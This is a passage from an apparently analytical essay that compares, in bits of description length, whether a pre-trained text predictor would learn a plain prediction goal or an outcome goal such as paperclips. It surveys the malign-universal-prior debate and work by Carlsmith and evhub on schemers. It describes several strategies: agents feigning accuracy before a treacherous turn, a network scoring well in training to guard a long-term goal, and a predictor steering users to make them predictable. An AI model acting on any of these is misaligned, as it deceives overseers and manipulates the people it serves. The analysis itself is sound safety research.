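Fan and colleagues tried other kinds of label on a model of similar size. With either full web addresses or fine-grained quality scores, the model did as well after 60 billion tokens as an ordinary model did after 100 billion. Coarse labels, such as one of three quality levels, made no noticeable difference when placed before the text. The team also put labels after the document and trained the network to predict them. Predicting the web address barely raised the average score on nine tests (from 46.7% to 46.8%), but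 predicting a detailed description of topic and format raised it to 47.3%.

Ordinary pre-training provides no labels, so a network has to infer the source from the text. Fan and colleagues measured how much of this information a network's activations contain by training small classifiers, called probes, on them. Given at most the first 100 tokens of a Guardian article, probes on the later layers identified with 100% accuracy which of 13 journalists had written it. *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* (2025) reports that, in experiments with artificial grammars, networks trained with labels were worse than those trained without them at inferring such hidden properties from a short prompt, but did as well with a longer one.

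Predictors therefore represent a good deal about where text comes from. An instrumental predictor or a loose collection of heuristics would need the same information to reach the same loss, and none of these experiments tested for a goal that refers to the source. The experiments support the premise that the facts about a data source belong to the world model, but they don't show what a network would do with those facts on the newspaper page.

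### What base models register about their own training

A goal that refers to "the training set, given that I'm in training" requires the network to represent, in some way, that it is in training. The relevant networks are base models, which have been pre-trained but not trained further as assistants.

In deployment a network reads back the tokens it has just produced, which it normally doesn't do in pre-training, so it is useful to test whether a base model reacts to its own text. Asvin G. and Lindsey (2026), in *From Simulation to Enaction*, measured how spread out a model's predictions are while it reads answers written by itself and by other models. The assistant version of Llama-3.1-70B was clearly more confident when reading its own answers than when reading those of four other models, while the base version showed almost no difference. But the base version was reading the assistant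 version's answers, so this comparison alone is weak evidence of how a base model treats its own text. A second experiment avoided this problem by testing the 32-billion-weight model OLMo-3 at four stages of training, each time on text from that same stage. The higher confidence on its own text was essentially absent in the base model, appeared after the first round of assistant training, and grew in later rounds.

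This suggests that base models can barely distinguish their own output from other text. They do have some sensitivity to the difference, since base Llama's predictions became more confident over the course of a text when the researchers sampled only its likelier tokens. But if a base model treats deployment much like more of the corpus, the condition "given that I'm in training" may take no bits to specify, because the network never represents the alternative. The model would then treat the newspaper page as though it had come from the corpus.

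Networks can retain some trace of what was in their training data. In *Fresh in memory*, Krasheninnikov, Turner and Krueger (2025) fine-tuned the pre-trained model Llama-3.2-1B on six successive sets of facts about 16,000 famous people, replacing their names with made-up ones so that nothing from pre-training could help. Probes of the model's activations could distinguish people in the first set from people in the last with about 90% accuracy, including people the probes hadn't seen. The model could also report the stage about 80% of the time for names left out of that training, but it needed extra training to do so. After 30 more passes through all the facts in mixed order, the probes were right about 63% of the time, where guessing gives 50%. The activations also separated names the model had seen from names it had never seen. A goal about the contents of the training set could rely on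 a signal like this, though the experiment shows only that the signal exists after fine-tuning in distinct stages.

Base models' statements about themselves are weaker evidence. Maczan (2026), in *As a Language Model*, asked eight open base models and their assistant versions questions such as what happens computationally as they respond. Base models gave disclaimers of the "I'm just an AI" kind in 12% of their answers. The assistant versions did so in 53% with their usual chat formatting and in 36% without it. Answers that change this much when formatting is removed are a poor guide to what the network represents about itself. Base models could also produce these disclaimers by imitating chatbot transcripts on the web. Maczan cites earlier work in which base models scored above chance on facts about their own situation, but a network can learn many facts about language models from reading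 about them.

*Strangers to Themselves* (2026) uses a measure designed to get around this problem. How often a model agrees with statements about its behaviour is similar from one model to the next, so general knowledge of language models is enough to predict it. A model may also affirm a behaviour more often when the affirmative answer is "yes" than when it is "no". The size of this gap barely correlates across models, so predicting it requires knowledge of the particular model. The paper finds that deployed models lack self-knowledge and attributes this to training, which does not select for an accurate model of oneself. It also tests whether fine-tuning a model on its own measured behaviour can supply that knowledge. If the paper is right about the cause, pre-training would not easily produce a target defined by the network's own training run, because that target requires self-knowledge,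 unlike a physical source or a general search over sources.

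## How many bits it takes to locate a data stream

The only attempts to count the bits in a data-source rule come from a debate about a more abstract object, mathematician Ray Solomonoff's universal prior. This is the general inductor's simplicity prior over every program that could have produced the data.

The debate is about whether programs containing hostile agents hold most of the prior's weight, which would make the prior "malign". To answer this, participants had to compare the lengths of different rules for picking one data stream out of a universe.

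### Physics plus a reading rule

Suppose someone builds a camera in 2020, records its output as a string of bits, and uses the universal prior to predict the next bit. One program that prints this string does so by simulating our universe. The simulation may take few bits to specify if the laws of physics and the starting conditions are simple. To print the string, the program also needs a reading rule, which specifies where in the simulation to look, when to start, and how to turn the state of some piece of matter into zeros and ones.

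The computer engineer Wei Dai, whom Cole Wyeth (2025) quotes in *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument*, divides the length of such a program into three terms:

K(laws) + K(starting conditions | laws) + K(location | laws, starting conditions).

A rough way to gauge the size of the last term is to count the bits needed to specify where and when the camera takes its first reading. The observable universe has a volume of about 4 × 10⁸⁰ cubic metres, so specifying one cubic centimetre of it takes about 288 bits. Specifying one microsecond in its 13.8-billion-year history takes about 79 more, so the coordinates need fewer than 400 bits in total. This is only an illustration, and it leaves out the harder part of the rule, which is following the camera as the Earth moves and decoding what its sensor registers.

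Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, illustrated the difficulty by supposing that physics were the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by simple local rules. A dataset on a hard drive would then be an intricate pattern of cells moving across the grid. A short instruction such as "print a 1 whenever this rule applies" could not read it, so the program would need a lot of extra code to find and decode it.

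The shortest program might not divide into a simulation and a reading rule, although most participants in the debate assume it does. The same bits could help specify both.

### An easier output channel

In a 2016 essay, Christiano argued that a shorter program could print the same string, because agents inside the program would arrange for the right output.

The program simulates some simple universe, not necessarily ours, for a very long time. Christiano guessed that a Turing machine (an idealised computer that follows a small table of rules) with only two to four internal states can probably run a universe rich enough for life. Life appears somewhere and spreads, until agents with preferences control most of what happens. The program doesn't have to describe these agents, because they evolve from the simulated physics.

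Some of their civilisations discover that their physics is simple. They infer that anyone using the universal prior gives weight to programs that contain them, so their behaviour can affect that person's predictions. A civilisation that wants this influence looks for the simplest rules somebody might use to read bits out of its universe. If the universe is a grid that began with a single non-zero cell, one such rule is to read that cell. Other short rules might read the highest-energy events or the most frequent pattern. The civilisation then writes its message in as many of these places as it can control.

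The message copies a data stream, such as the recording from the camera, from a world where people rely on the prior. It stays accurate long enough to gain weight and then departs from the truth at an important moment. Alignment researchers call this a treacherous turn.

Christiano gave two reasons why this program might be shorter than the ordinary one. First, the civilisation builds its beacon to be easy to read from outside the universe, and nobody designed the camera for that. Second, the civilisation copies only streams that matter to somebody's decisions, a restriction he called the anthropic update. If one candidate stream in a quadrillion matters, this restriction saves about 50 bits compared with picking the camera's stream out of all the candidates.

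Rare behaviour by the agents adds little to the description length. A strategy that one civilisation in a thousand adopts adds only 10 bits. Christiano thought that such programs plausibly hold more than a millionth or a billionth of the prior, excluding programs that do nothing interesting. Those fractions correspond to a length of 20 to 30 bits.

### Cohen's reply

Michael Cohen, another AI safety researcher, replied in 2021. His main objection was that the agents cannot find out which rule reads their universe. In his version of the setup, the machine computes the universe on "work tapes" and prints to a separate output tape, and nothing on the output tape affects the universe. For every machine that prints a 1 in some situation, an equally likely machine prints a 0 in the same situation.

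He gave an example with 80 situations and three possible actions in each: print a 0, print a 1 or do nothing. That makes 3⁸⁰ equally likely output rules, so guessing the whole rule correctly would take about 127 bits. Greater intelligence wouldn't help, because the agents have no evidence to reason from.

Christiano answered that swapping zeros and ones halves the weight of the ordinary camera program too, so it doesn't change the comparison. The agents also don't need to guess the whole rule, because they can ignore rules that nobody could control, and they can write to many channels at once. Cohen conceded that if the agents write a particular 1,000-bit string somewhere in their world, the string becomes more likely to appear in the output, because the output is probably simple relative to the world. But he still thought this gave them very imprecise control.

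Cohen also doubted that the agents would want to try. He said most simple machines would start printing long before life evolved. And if the agents believed someone was simulating them to get accurate output, he thought most would want to keep it accurate, since an error could end the simulation. Christiano replied that the ordinary program has to wait too, because the camera doesn't exist until 2020. He also said he was imagining people who reason about the prior without running its programs.

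Their numbers bear only on Cohen's last objection, which is that a program could make the anthropic update directly, without a civilisation. It would search possible worlds for data streams that decision-makers rely on and print one. This would save as many bits, without any agents who might later distort the output. If this program is shorter than one that relies on agents, honest predictions should usually outweigh distorted ones.

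### The estimates

In the comments under his post, Cohen estimated a range for the length of each step. He thought each range had a 50% chance of containing the estimate he would reach if he spent an hour on it.

| Item | Cohen's estimate (bits) | Range (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| Agents emerge | 18 | 10–50 |
| The program has not yet started printing | 18 | 10–30 |
| Agents guess correctly about an output channel they can control | 40, later 25 | 18–150, later 15–60 |
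| They decide to copy the streams that matter | 15 | 8–35 |
| They decide on a treacherous turn | 5 | 1–12 |
| **Sum for the route through agents** | **96, later 81** | |
| **Direct program for the anthropic update** | **30** | 18–100 |
| Locating this camera among the streams that matter | no estimate | same for both |

On these figures, the route through agents is 66 bits longer than the direct program, or 51 bits after Cohen's revision. Even 51 bits is a factor of about two quadrillion. But the ranges are wide enough to reverse the result. The route through agents takes 44 bits if every item is at the bottom of its range, while the direct program could take 100. Cohen expected his errors to run in the same direction, which makes that combination less likely.

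Christiano proposed replacing the first three items with a single program that searches many worlds for some pattern that agents could engineer, rather than giving his own figure for each item. He thought this search was extremely likely to be easier to specify than a search for important predictions. Cohen agreed that the change would save many bits, and his very preliminary guess was that the two searches were within 8 to 15 bits of each other. His estimates for the agents' two decisions add up to 20 bits, so only about one civilisation in a million would make both. Christiano found that surprisingly low but "not totally indefensible".

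Christiano's essay implied a length of 20 to 30 bits for the route through agents, while Cohen's sum is 81 to 96 bits. Their estimates still differed by at least 50 bits after a long exchange in which Christiano and Cohen each restated the other's position in detail. Estimates made this way are too rough to rank two goals whose descriptions differ by a few dozen bits.

The table also has no number for the camera's location. Cohen left it out because it is the same for both programs. Christiano called it one of two "giant" numbers and preferred to reason about the difference directly. The debate therefore includes estimates for two ways of shortening an ordinary reading rule, but none for the rule's full length.

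### What a long record leaves to the agents

John Wentworth, an alignment researcher who reviewed a later summary of the argument, thought it overlooked a guarantee that comes with Solomonoff induction. The guarantee follows from the way the predictor averages over programs. If Q is any program in the mixture and has a length of K(Q) bits, the mixture gives the data D at least 2^(−K(Q)) times the probability that Q gives them. Taking minus the logarithm of both sides,

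loss of the mixture on D ≤ loss of Q on D + K(Q).

However long the data are, the mixture's total extra loss compared with Q is at most K(Q) bits, so the average extra loss per prediction shrinks towards zero. Wentworth concluded that in any world a program could compute, agents in the prior have "zero degrees of freedom" for lasting influence. Nobody can work out in advance how much data it takes to bring the average extra loss close to zero, because K(Q) is uncomputable.

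Suppose the ordinary camera program takes 400 bits. Each time the agents lead the predictor to assign a probability of one in a million to what happens, the predictor loses about 20 bits, so they can do this at most about 20 times before reaching the bound. That is a negligible number of errors over a trillion predictions, but one of them could come at a decisive moment.

Christiano replied that the agents could behave well everywhere except on important decisions where no feedback arrives, and that the bound doesn't help there because nobody adds the loss to the record. He agreed that the problem disappears if people get feedback on every important decision and have time to recover from a catastrophe. He also thought the problem was unlikely to be very important in realistic cases, since it requires the predictor to be much weaker than the agents inside its own hypotheses, which is a situation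 to avoid anyway.

Wentworth himself pointed out an exception. Solomonoff induction isn't computable, so the guarantee doesn't cover a world whose behaviour depends on the inductor's predictions, as in a self-fulfilling prophecy. He concluded that the danger comes from the prior combined with particular environments, and he expected it to go away once researchers have a good general treatment of predictors that are part of the world they predict.

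The prior's uncomputability also causes trouble for the agents. In *Am I confused about the "malign universal prior" argument?*, nostalgebraist (2024) observed that reasoners inside a program can't use an uncomputable prior exactly, or simulate anyone else doing so. It is then unclear how they could search for universes where people use it. They could look for people who use an approximation, but then the argument has to work for that approximation.

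### Wyeth's reassessment

Wyeth had been sceptical of the malign prior argument for a different reason. He thought that if correct reasoning gives some weight to being in a simulation, taking that possibility seriously isn't an error that anybody can exploit. By April 2025 he had partly changed his mind. Solomonoff induction has no built-in assumption that its observations come from a computer or a brain rather than the inside of a star or a random cloud of dust. It therefore has to use bits to specify a fact that any real predictor could assume.

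Locating the planet can take fewer bits in the agents' universe, which Wyeth calls Adversaria. Its inhabitants only want to influence decision-makers, so they simulate only planets that have them, and this removes most of the bits needed to locate the planet. Running many simulations saves more bits. In Wei Dai's version, the inhabitants run a trillion simulations, each with about the same weight as the real planet. At one bit per halving, a trillion copies save about 40 bits.

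But the program also has to specify Adversaria's physics. Wyeth wasn't sure which side of the comparison takes more bits, but he argued that Adversaria can't have a large advantage. Its physics produces intelligent life that spreads everywhere, so "intelligence" must be easy to describe given that physics, and a direct reading rule could use the same description to find the planet.

He also listed what Adversaria would need. It must be simple and evolve intelligent life fairly early, because a very late time may take too many bits to specify. It also needs enough computing power for the simulations, and its inhabitants must care a great deal about influencing other mathematical universes. Its advantage fades over time because moments with short descriptions become rarer, so a predictor whose data contains no interventions gradually learns not to predict any, although this could take many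 years. Wyeth concluded that the argument isn't obviously flawed but that the prior "probably isn't malign 'in practice'", and he wasn't sure the question matters for alignment.

### From programs to trained networks

The bits in this debate measure the length of hypotheses about data. Each hypothesis is a program in the universal prior, and its length covers a world and a way of reading data out of it. The program needn't have an objective, even if it simulates agents who do. The description of a network's goal doesn't include the world model, which is already available. It would therefore be a mistake to add Cohen's 30 bits, or his 81, to the description length of a prediction goal.

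Locating the source is also a different problem for a network, because its connection to the data exists before training begins. Developers feed tokens into its input and score its output, so it doesn't have to start from the laws of physics and search the universe for a website. It learns about the world from the text, in terms of newspapers, forums, authors and dates. Naming one website in a billion in those terms takes about 30 bits, compared with several hundred for coordinates in space and time.

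A commenter on Wyeth's post proposed a version of Solomonoff induction that is closer to real predictors because it considers only programs below a fixed length and running time. It satisfies the same kind of bound, making at most K(Q) bits of extra error compared with any program Q within those limits. Another commenter replied that limiting running time would usually rule out our own universe as a hypothesis, since simulating it takes an enormous amount of computation, and would leave only shortcuts and approximations, possibly including other inductors with goals of their own. This commenter offered to pay perhaps $400 for a post explaining why the error bounds rule such programs out.

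Vanessa Kosoy, a mathematician who works on alignment theory, thinks the danger does extend to neural networks. She says the argument requires only a preference for simple explanations, hypotheses that refer directly to the predictor's own observations, and enough reasoning ability to work out what civilisations in other universes would do. Her account is a reason to worry about what a very capable predictor might infer, but it still doesn't measure the length of the predictor's goal.

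### Location knowledge that repays its bits

Under the two-part code, a network that stores L bits of knowledge about where its text comes from shortens the total description length if those bits reduce its total loss over the corpus by more than L bits.

Suppose documents average 1,000 tokens, and knowing which websites the corpus draws on, and in what proportions, saves one bit per document. Most of the saving would come in the first few words, before the text itself reveals much about its source. One bit per document is 0.001 bits per token. Over a corpus of 10¹³ tokens the saving is

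0.001 × 10¹³ = 10¹⁰ bits.

These figures are invented, but the conclusion doesn't depend much on them. The saving of ten billion bits is about 27 million times the length of the crude address in space and time. If the scraping and filtering process took a million bits to describe, the saving would still be 10,000 times as large. A saving of one ten-millionth of a bit per token would be enough to offset the length of that description.

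So a learner that minimised the two-part total would store almost any fact about its source that improved its predictions even slightly. An instrumental predictor would store the same facts, so the length of the source's address does not affect the comparison between goals.

### Choices the corpus doesn't test

The calculation doesn't apply to the choice of how the source extends beyond the corpus. In the earlier example of the newspaper page from 2027, the choice is between physical-source rules with and without an end date. A network would store the end date under either rule, since knowing when the corpus ends helps it predict the dates in the text.

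The two rules agree on every token in training, so L(D | H) is the same ten billion bits for both. If one rule takes 5 more bits to write down, the simplicity prior makes it 32 times less likely than the other, and a corpus a thousand times larger wouldn't change those odds as long as the rules still agreed on all of it. The same reasoning applies to a treacherous turn. Cohen estimated that the decision to make one takes 5 bits to describe, and no data from before the turn can be evidence against it.

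The shorter rule may not be the one developers want. They could change the odds by adding training text on which the two rules disagree. If the rule they want is 5 bits longer but its loss on one added document is 20 bits lower, it is favored by 15 bits, or odds of about 33,000 to 1. Fine-tuning on text from after the original end date might supply such documents. But developers can't get genuine text from future years, so length still decides between rules that disagree only on that text.

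## What a goal about world outcomes must specify

In the toy calculation with pseudocode, the outcome maximiser took 20 bits because a single reference to `expected_paperclips` specified its whole goal. This generously assumed that the world model already computes the expected number of paperclips, over the whole future, for each possible output of the network. A network that learned about the world in order to predict text would rarely need that number. If the world model doesn't compute it, the description of the goal has to include instructions for doing so.

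### The parts of a paperclip goal

The goal needs a concept in the world model that picks out paperclips, and a way to determine the number of paperclips in any state of the world, including states that no training text describes. It needs a time horizon to specify which moments count. It also needs a link to action, which identifies one event in the world model as the network's own output and makes the expected number of paperclips depend on that event.

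The outcome goal's "camera" does the reading, and Hubinger and colleagues concede that it has to work "in any possible world state". *Ontology identification problem*, an article on the AI alignment website Arbital, includes the other parts in its design for an imaginary agent that has unlimited computing power and makes diamonds. The agent runs a function that counts diamond in any universe it can simulate. It has a map from each simulated universe to its own sensors and actions. For each possible action, it adds up the diamond it expects over a finite time horizon, assuming that its future self will keep maximising diamond, and it takes the action with the highest total.

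A goal about paperclips has to apply to the states of the world that the network infers from text. A text predictor could satisfy a goal about tokens that mention paperclips without any paperclips existing, just as, in Arbital's example, an agent whose goal is webcam pictures of diamonds can succeed by putting pictures in front of the webcam. A good predictor represents states of the world to some extent, but perhaps only as far as they help it predict the next few words. While reading a story set in an office, it may represent the stapler on the desk but not the number of paperclips in the world.

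In symbols, the network chooses the output q with the highest value of

E[ Σₜ N(paperclips, wₜ) | my output is q ],

where wₜ is the state of the world at time t and N counts the paperclips in it. At the earlier invented prices of 20 bits for a reference and 5 for a basic operation, this takes 20 bits for "paperclips", 5 for the count, 5 for the sum over times, 20 for "my output" and 5 for the expectation. The total is 55 bits, not 20. The predictor that scores its outputs, which took 35 bits, was 15 bits longer than the outcome maximiser and is now 20 bits shorter.

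These numbers are only illustrative, and a network that predicts human planners may already have a routine that combines the count, the sum and the expectation. But the reversal shows that the comparison depends heavily on whether the network already has `expected_paperclips`. Of the parts this goal requires, I least expect a pre-trained network to already have the reference to "my output", because base models seem to make little distinction between their own text and anyone else's.

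### Goals that give a reason to predict

Most goals about the world would make a network a very poor text predictor. Suppose a network's goal concerns only the number of paperclips on a certain desk one minute from now. Nothing it outputs in pre-training affects that number, so every output serves the goal equally well and the network has no reason to choose the accurate one. Its loss would be high, and further training would change the network.

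In *The goal guarding hypothesis*, Carlsmith says a schemer must understand that it is in training, have a goal that extends beyond the episode, and conclude that playing along serves this goal. Carlsmith uses "episode" to mean the period over which training responds to the consequences of an action. For a text predictor, this period is about as short as possible, because the loss on a token doesn't depend on anything the prediction causes.

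Knowledge about training is part of the world model, and the planner draws the conclusion, so the description of the goal gets longer only because the goal must cover outcomes after the episode. Even with such a goal, the network gains nothing by protecting it if the network believes that it will never affect the number of paperclips, or that its successor will make just as many.

Some goals that do give a network a reason to score well in training are harmless. Carlsmith's example is a network that wants its developers to get raises and scores well because this helps them. He doesn't count it as a schemer, because its plan doesn't involve gaining power for any AI. So an argument that training finds the shortest goal that leads to good predictions must also show that this goal is dangerous.

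Among the goals that work, the object doesn't affect the score. Gold coins, stamps and paperclips are equally good, evhub says, because each leads to the same behaviour in training. Training can therefore select whichever goal takes the fewest bits to specify. Carlsmith points out that if "maximize hydrogen" happened to be the shortest long-term goal, a network trained only to collect gold coins should end up with that goal instead. He is sceptical of such predictions, partly because he doubts that one can ignore the path training takes, and he notes that most stories about schemers give them goals with some connection to their training.

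The goal may not have to give much weight to the future, at least in pre-training. If paperclips count half as much to a network with each month of delay, and six months of training remain, then paperclips made just after training count for 1/64 as much as paperclips made today. An agent that could make some today might well prefer to do that. A text predictor in pre-training can't, so even a weight of 1/64 is enough to make it favour accurate predictions. But the goal's horizon must not end too early, because a hard cut-off after five months would give the network no reason to predict accurately.

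### Removing a time limit

People disagree about how a network would come to have such a horizon. In evhub's story about proxies, gradient descent turns a short-term proxy, such as gold coins in the current episode, into a long-term goal. He calls this "a really short and simple modification", because the network's existing planning would handle everything else.

Carlsmith suggests that the modification might not be necessary, because goals may have no time limit by default. A network that gets five minutes for a maths problem might learn the goal "solve this problem", which doesn't expire when the five minutes are up. Making the network indifferent to what happens afterwards would take extra work. In the toy bit counts, a cut-off date is one more reference, so the goal takes 75 bits with a time limit and 55 without one.

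In his comment on evhub's talk, Robert Kirk questioned how to count description lengths and also doubted that the change was so simple. He argued that the world model and planner must be able to plan for the long term, or at least represent it, before a long-term goal can have any effect. His second argument was that some proxies depend on time. An agent whose episodes are of similar length might learn to start wrapping up its work near the end, and it's unclear what the long-term version of that would be. Kirk called this second argument sketchy and said he couldn't think of a good example.

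A predictor's early proxies are likely to be things like closing an open bracket or finishing a sentence grammatically. Even without a time limit, these are habits of writing, not plans for the world. Kirk's point about planning is less convincing for a capable text predictor, which already has to represent the long-term plans of the people it predicts. But representing someone else's plan is different from using a planner to choose its own outputs, and gradient descent would still have to connect the two.

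Training also pushes against long-term goals that interfere with the task. Carlsmith imagines the maths network spending its five minutes writing a letter that asks the world to solve the problem within the next century, because it calculates that this makes a solution more likely. The network would score poorly. Even a long-term goal that leaves the answer unchanged may use up capacity that could have improved it, unless the goal also motivates the network to do well in training.

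A network may also measure time in tokens or simulation steps, which don't correspond to any fixed number of days, since training can pause and users can take hours to reply. Carlsmith thinks this makes goals that outlast the episode more likely, because keeping a goal within the episode means keeping it within a period of calendar time. But he also notes that a goal can stay within the episode without mentioning time. For example, a network might care whether its answer is honest but not what the answer leads to. A time limit adds bits only to a goal about consequences, so it adds none to "output what the world model expects next".

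Even if the goal without a limit is shorter, gradient descent has to be able to reach it in small steps that each reduce the loss. Carlsmith notes that making a network's curiosity slightly more long-term needn't produce scheming, particularly if the longer horizon still ends before the network could escape modification. He gives the analogy that if a person mostly wants to spend time with his family in the near future, very small changes to the strengths of his synapses probably wouldn't make him care chiefly about the distant future. Carlsmith doesn't consider this decisive, because people have also had the intuition that evolution couldn't produce eyes in small steps.

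A goal that never had a time limit avoids the problem. An agent might learn "get gold coins over all time" before it knows about training, when this goal works as well as the time-limited version. Developers could still train the goal out at this stage by offering the agent fewer coins now for more later and penalising it for accepting. They can't run this kind of test in pre-training, because a predictor doesn't face such a trade-off when predicting ordinary text.

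A goal about consequences does seem to have a shorter description without the limit, as evhub argues. Kirk and Carlsmith mostly doubt whether training would produce such a goal. Carlsmith thinks this also depends on how long the episodes are and whether developers deliberately train for long tasks. Pre-training on text involves neither long episodes nor deliberate training for long tasks. A predictor would also first need a proxy goal about the world that gradient descent could extend.

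### The planning between the goal and the prediction

An instrumental predictor also has to get from "more paperclips" to "give 'stove' a probability of 1/4". evhub thinks this takes extra computation but no extra description. Carlsmith isn't sure. He thinks schemers could need additional parameters to reason about the value of a good score and about when to stop cooperating, which other networks don't need to do.

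The disagreement is about how separable a network's parts are. As Carlsmith describes evhub's view, a "goal-achieving engine" works toward whatever goal is in the "goal slot", and putting in a different goal immediately redirects the engine. Carlsmith doubts that humans are built like this. If networks aren't either, a new goal also requires changes to the engine, and those changes add to the description length.

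Even a small amount of additional reasoning would affect the comparison. If it took 1,000 weights at 2 bits of precision each (invented figures again), it would add 2,000 bits to the description, far more than a short outcome goal could save over a prediction goal. On the other hand, the text a network learns from is full of people who do what is expected of them for later advantage, such as students who study a dull subject to pass an exam. A network that predicts them well already has some of this reasoning and may only need to apply it to itself.

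The network could avoid repeating the reasoning by storing the conclusion as a rule to predict accurately until training is over. But then it contains an ordinary predictor, a test for whether training is over, and an outcome goal that has no effect on its outputs during training. Deleting the test and the goal would leave a network with a shorter description and the same loss. The instrumental predictor can therefore have the shorter description only if it derives the need to predict again each time.

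### Accuracy over the long run

The outcome goal closest to next-token prediction is long-run predictive accuracy. "Make predictions come out accurate" sounds almost the same as "score well on this token, taking the world as given", but it gives the network a reason to influence what it predicts.

A phone keyboard that displays its guess for the next word can influence what the user types. Suppose the user is about to type something unusual, and the keyboard's most accurate guess would have a loss of 4 bits, as would each of the 50 words after it, for a total of 204. If the keyboard displays a stock phrase instead, its loss on this word rises to 10 bits, but the user then types more predictable words, which average 3 bits each, and the total falls to 160. A network that maximises long-run accuracy would accept the worse first prediction because it reduces the total loss by 44 bits, while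 a network whose goal covers only the current word would not.

Limiting the goal to one token isn't enough to prevent influence. If the user accepts 90% of the words the keyboard displays, the keyboard can display any common word, give it a probability of 90%, and have a loss of only about 0.15 bits whenever the user accepts it. To have no reason to steer the user, a predictor must therefore have a goal that covers only the current token, and it must take that token's probabilities as fixed.

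In English these restrictions sound like extra clauses. In mathematics they are omissions. The restricted predictor chooses q to maximise

Σₓ p(x) log q(x),

where the world model computes p before the choice and q doesn't affect it. The long-run agent chooses a whole series of outputs to maximise

E[ Σₖ log qₖ(xₖ) | my outputs are q₁, q₂, … ],

where xₖ is the correct token at step k. This contains a sum over later steps and makes the tokens depend on the outputs. With the invented prices from before, the goals compare as follows.

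| Part | Paperclips | Long-run accuracy | Accuracy on this token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference to the object | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Reading off its value | 5 (count) | 5 (logarithm) | 15 (logarithm, product, sum over tokens) |
| Time horizon | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Link to action | 25 | 25 | 0 |
| **Total bits** | **55** | **55** | **35** |

The predictor that has only an output rule still takes 20 bits.

Whether the restrictions would lengthen the description of a real network's goal depends on what the network has already learned. If it has a general planner that works out the consequences of its outputs, it needs an exception to ignore some of them, so the restricted goal is longer. If it has only learned to compute p from the text and output it, it would have to add a model of its own influence to pursue long-run accuracy. Pre-training seems more likely to produce the second kind of network, because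 the network's outputs never affect the text during training, so modeling their effects wouldn't reduce the loss.

Training gives the two goals the same score. The corpus fixes every xₖ in advance, so the expectation splits into a separate term for each token, and the best series of outputs is the best output at each step. A bad prediction at one step can't make later text easier to predict, and training doesn't directly reward a network for making one. However, in a transformer, the standard architecture for language models, the computation at one token can reuse results from earlier tokens, so gradient descent may give up a little accuracy on one token to compute something useful for later ones. This tradeoff affects only the network's internal computation and doesn't reward attempts to change the text.

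Long-run accuracy also has the difficulties of both next-token prediction and other goals about the world. It needs a data-source rule, because it depends on some standard for the correct continuation, as well as a horizon and a link to action. However, it resembles what training rewards. If Carlsmith is right that schemers' goals would probably have some connection to their training, a text predictor is more likely to end up with this goal than with the goal of making paperclips.

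### Concepts that change

The twenty bits for "paperclips" specify a reference to whatever the world model currently represents as paperclips. Specifying an exact goal could take many more. In *Diamond maximizer*, Yudkowsky (2015) posed the problem of specifying an agent that, given vast computing power, would make as much diamond as possible. He chose diamond because its definition, carbon atoms each covalently bonded to four other carbon atoms, seems precise.

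Arbital's article shows how this could go wrong with an agent that can only consider universes made of classical atoms, which physicists around 1900 thought were indivisible. The agent represents carbon as an object of type 6, and its goal counts the type-6 objects with bonds to four others. Real atoms have parts, so our universe contains no such objects. When experiments reveal those parts, the agent can't switch to nuclear physics. The simplest explanation it can consider is that an enormous computer made of classical atoms is simulating quantum physics and controlling its webcam. It then tries to make diamonds in the universe outside the computer, and no longer cares about most of what happens in ours.

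An agent that could adopt nuclear physics would need a way to find its old goal in the new model, for instance by deciding that "carbon" means a nucleus with six protons. Arbital's article says that nobody has proposed a formula for doing this. Any such formula would also have to decide borderline cases. Carbon-14 forms the same chemical bonds as ordinary carbon but has two extra neutrons, and the original goal doesn't determine whether it counts. Each such decision makes an exact goal longer. The same problem would arise without new physics if the agent found a more efficient way to represent diamonds. A network's representations change throughout training, so this could happen many times to a learned objective.

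Wentworth discusses a related difficulty in *The Pointers Problem*. People mostly value latent variables in their world models, which they infer rather than observe directly, and some of these don't correspond to anything in the world. If there are no ghosts, the goal of making ghosts happy can't be satisfied, and it can't clearly fail either. But the concept of a tree corresponds to a pattern in the world, and Wentworth expects that even an alien with a very different world model would recognise it, because studying one tree helps predict others.

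Paperclips are more like trees than ghosts, so a reference to them would probably survive most improvements to a world model. The only doubts would be about cases such as a hairpin used to hold papers together. Wentworth's problem is also harder than the one that arises for a learned objective. He asks how an AI could identify the objects of human values using its own, different concepts. A network's goal refers to its own world model, so a problem arises only when that model changes.

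Abram Demski, replying to Wentworth, argued against looking for one general method of matching concepts between models, because the right way to handle a mismatch depends on the agent's own preferences. People have faced such mismatches when they discovered that something they valued didn't exist. On this view, there is no independent standard for what a trained network's paperclip goal should become. A developer who wanted real diamonds would have to specify the right rule for carrying the goal from one model to another, but a network that acquires a crude goal by accident can use whatever rule is shortest.

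Training wouldn't correct that choice, because an instrumental predictor gives the same probabilities whether or not its goal includes hairpins. A crude outcome goal can therefore stay short, since the instrumental predictor doesn't need any bits to specify whether hairpins are included, just as a predictor doesn't need bits to specify how to treat a newspaper from 2027.

The goal can't be arbitrarily vague, though. If the world model changed so much that "paperclips" no longer referred to anything, every output would score the same and the network would lose its reason to predict well. The network also has to expect its goal to stay roughly the same, or it has little to gain by trying to protect it. Carlsmith argues that when training strongly favours simple goals, a network may have no incentive to predict well to protect its goal if it knows that training will keep simplifying that goal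 anyway.

Changes in a network's concepts affect the prediction goal less, because tokens are part of the network's input and output. Arbital's article observes that one can interpret a sequence predictor's output as a prediction of the bits from a webcam without knowing how the predictor works inside, but nobody would know where to look inside it for diamonds. Likewise, a network could completely revise its understanding of newspapers and keep the same vocabulary of tokens. This stability saves the prediction goal few bits in practice, because pre-training doesn't require an instrumental predictor to have an exact concept of paperclips. The advantage would be large if training required a goal to keep its exact meaning.

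## How large the difference can be when both goals share a world model

Robert Kirk objected to evhub's comparison, arguing that if an instrumental predictor has a reference to the training goal, a network that simply wants to predict can use the same reference.

He imagined the world model, the planner and the goal all using one set of internal concepts. A goal would then be one of these concepts, or a weighted combination of a few of them. He added that if one reference specifies the whole training goal, switching a network to that goal should be as easy as giving it a long-term goal. It might even be easier, because the planner wouldn't need to look as far ahead.

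### Deriving the reference at run time

evhub's reply is that the instrumental predictor derives the training goal at run time. Whether this answers Kirk depends on what the world model stores.

At one extreme, the weights store little more than the laws of physics, and the network derives everything else about its situation as it runs. The weights then contain no concept of the training goal to refer to, so a network that pursued that goal directly would have to store a description of it, while the instrumental predictor would not. The reply holds in this case, and Kirk later accepted it for this kind of world model.

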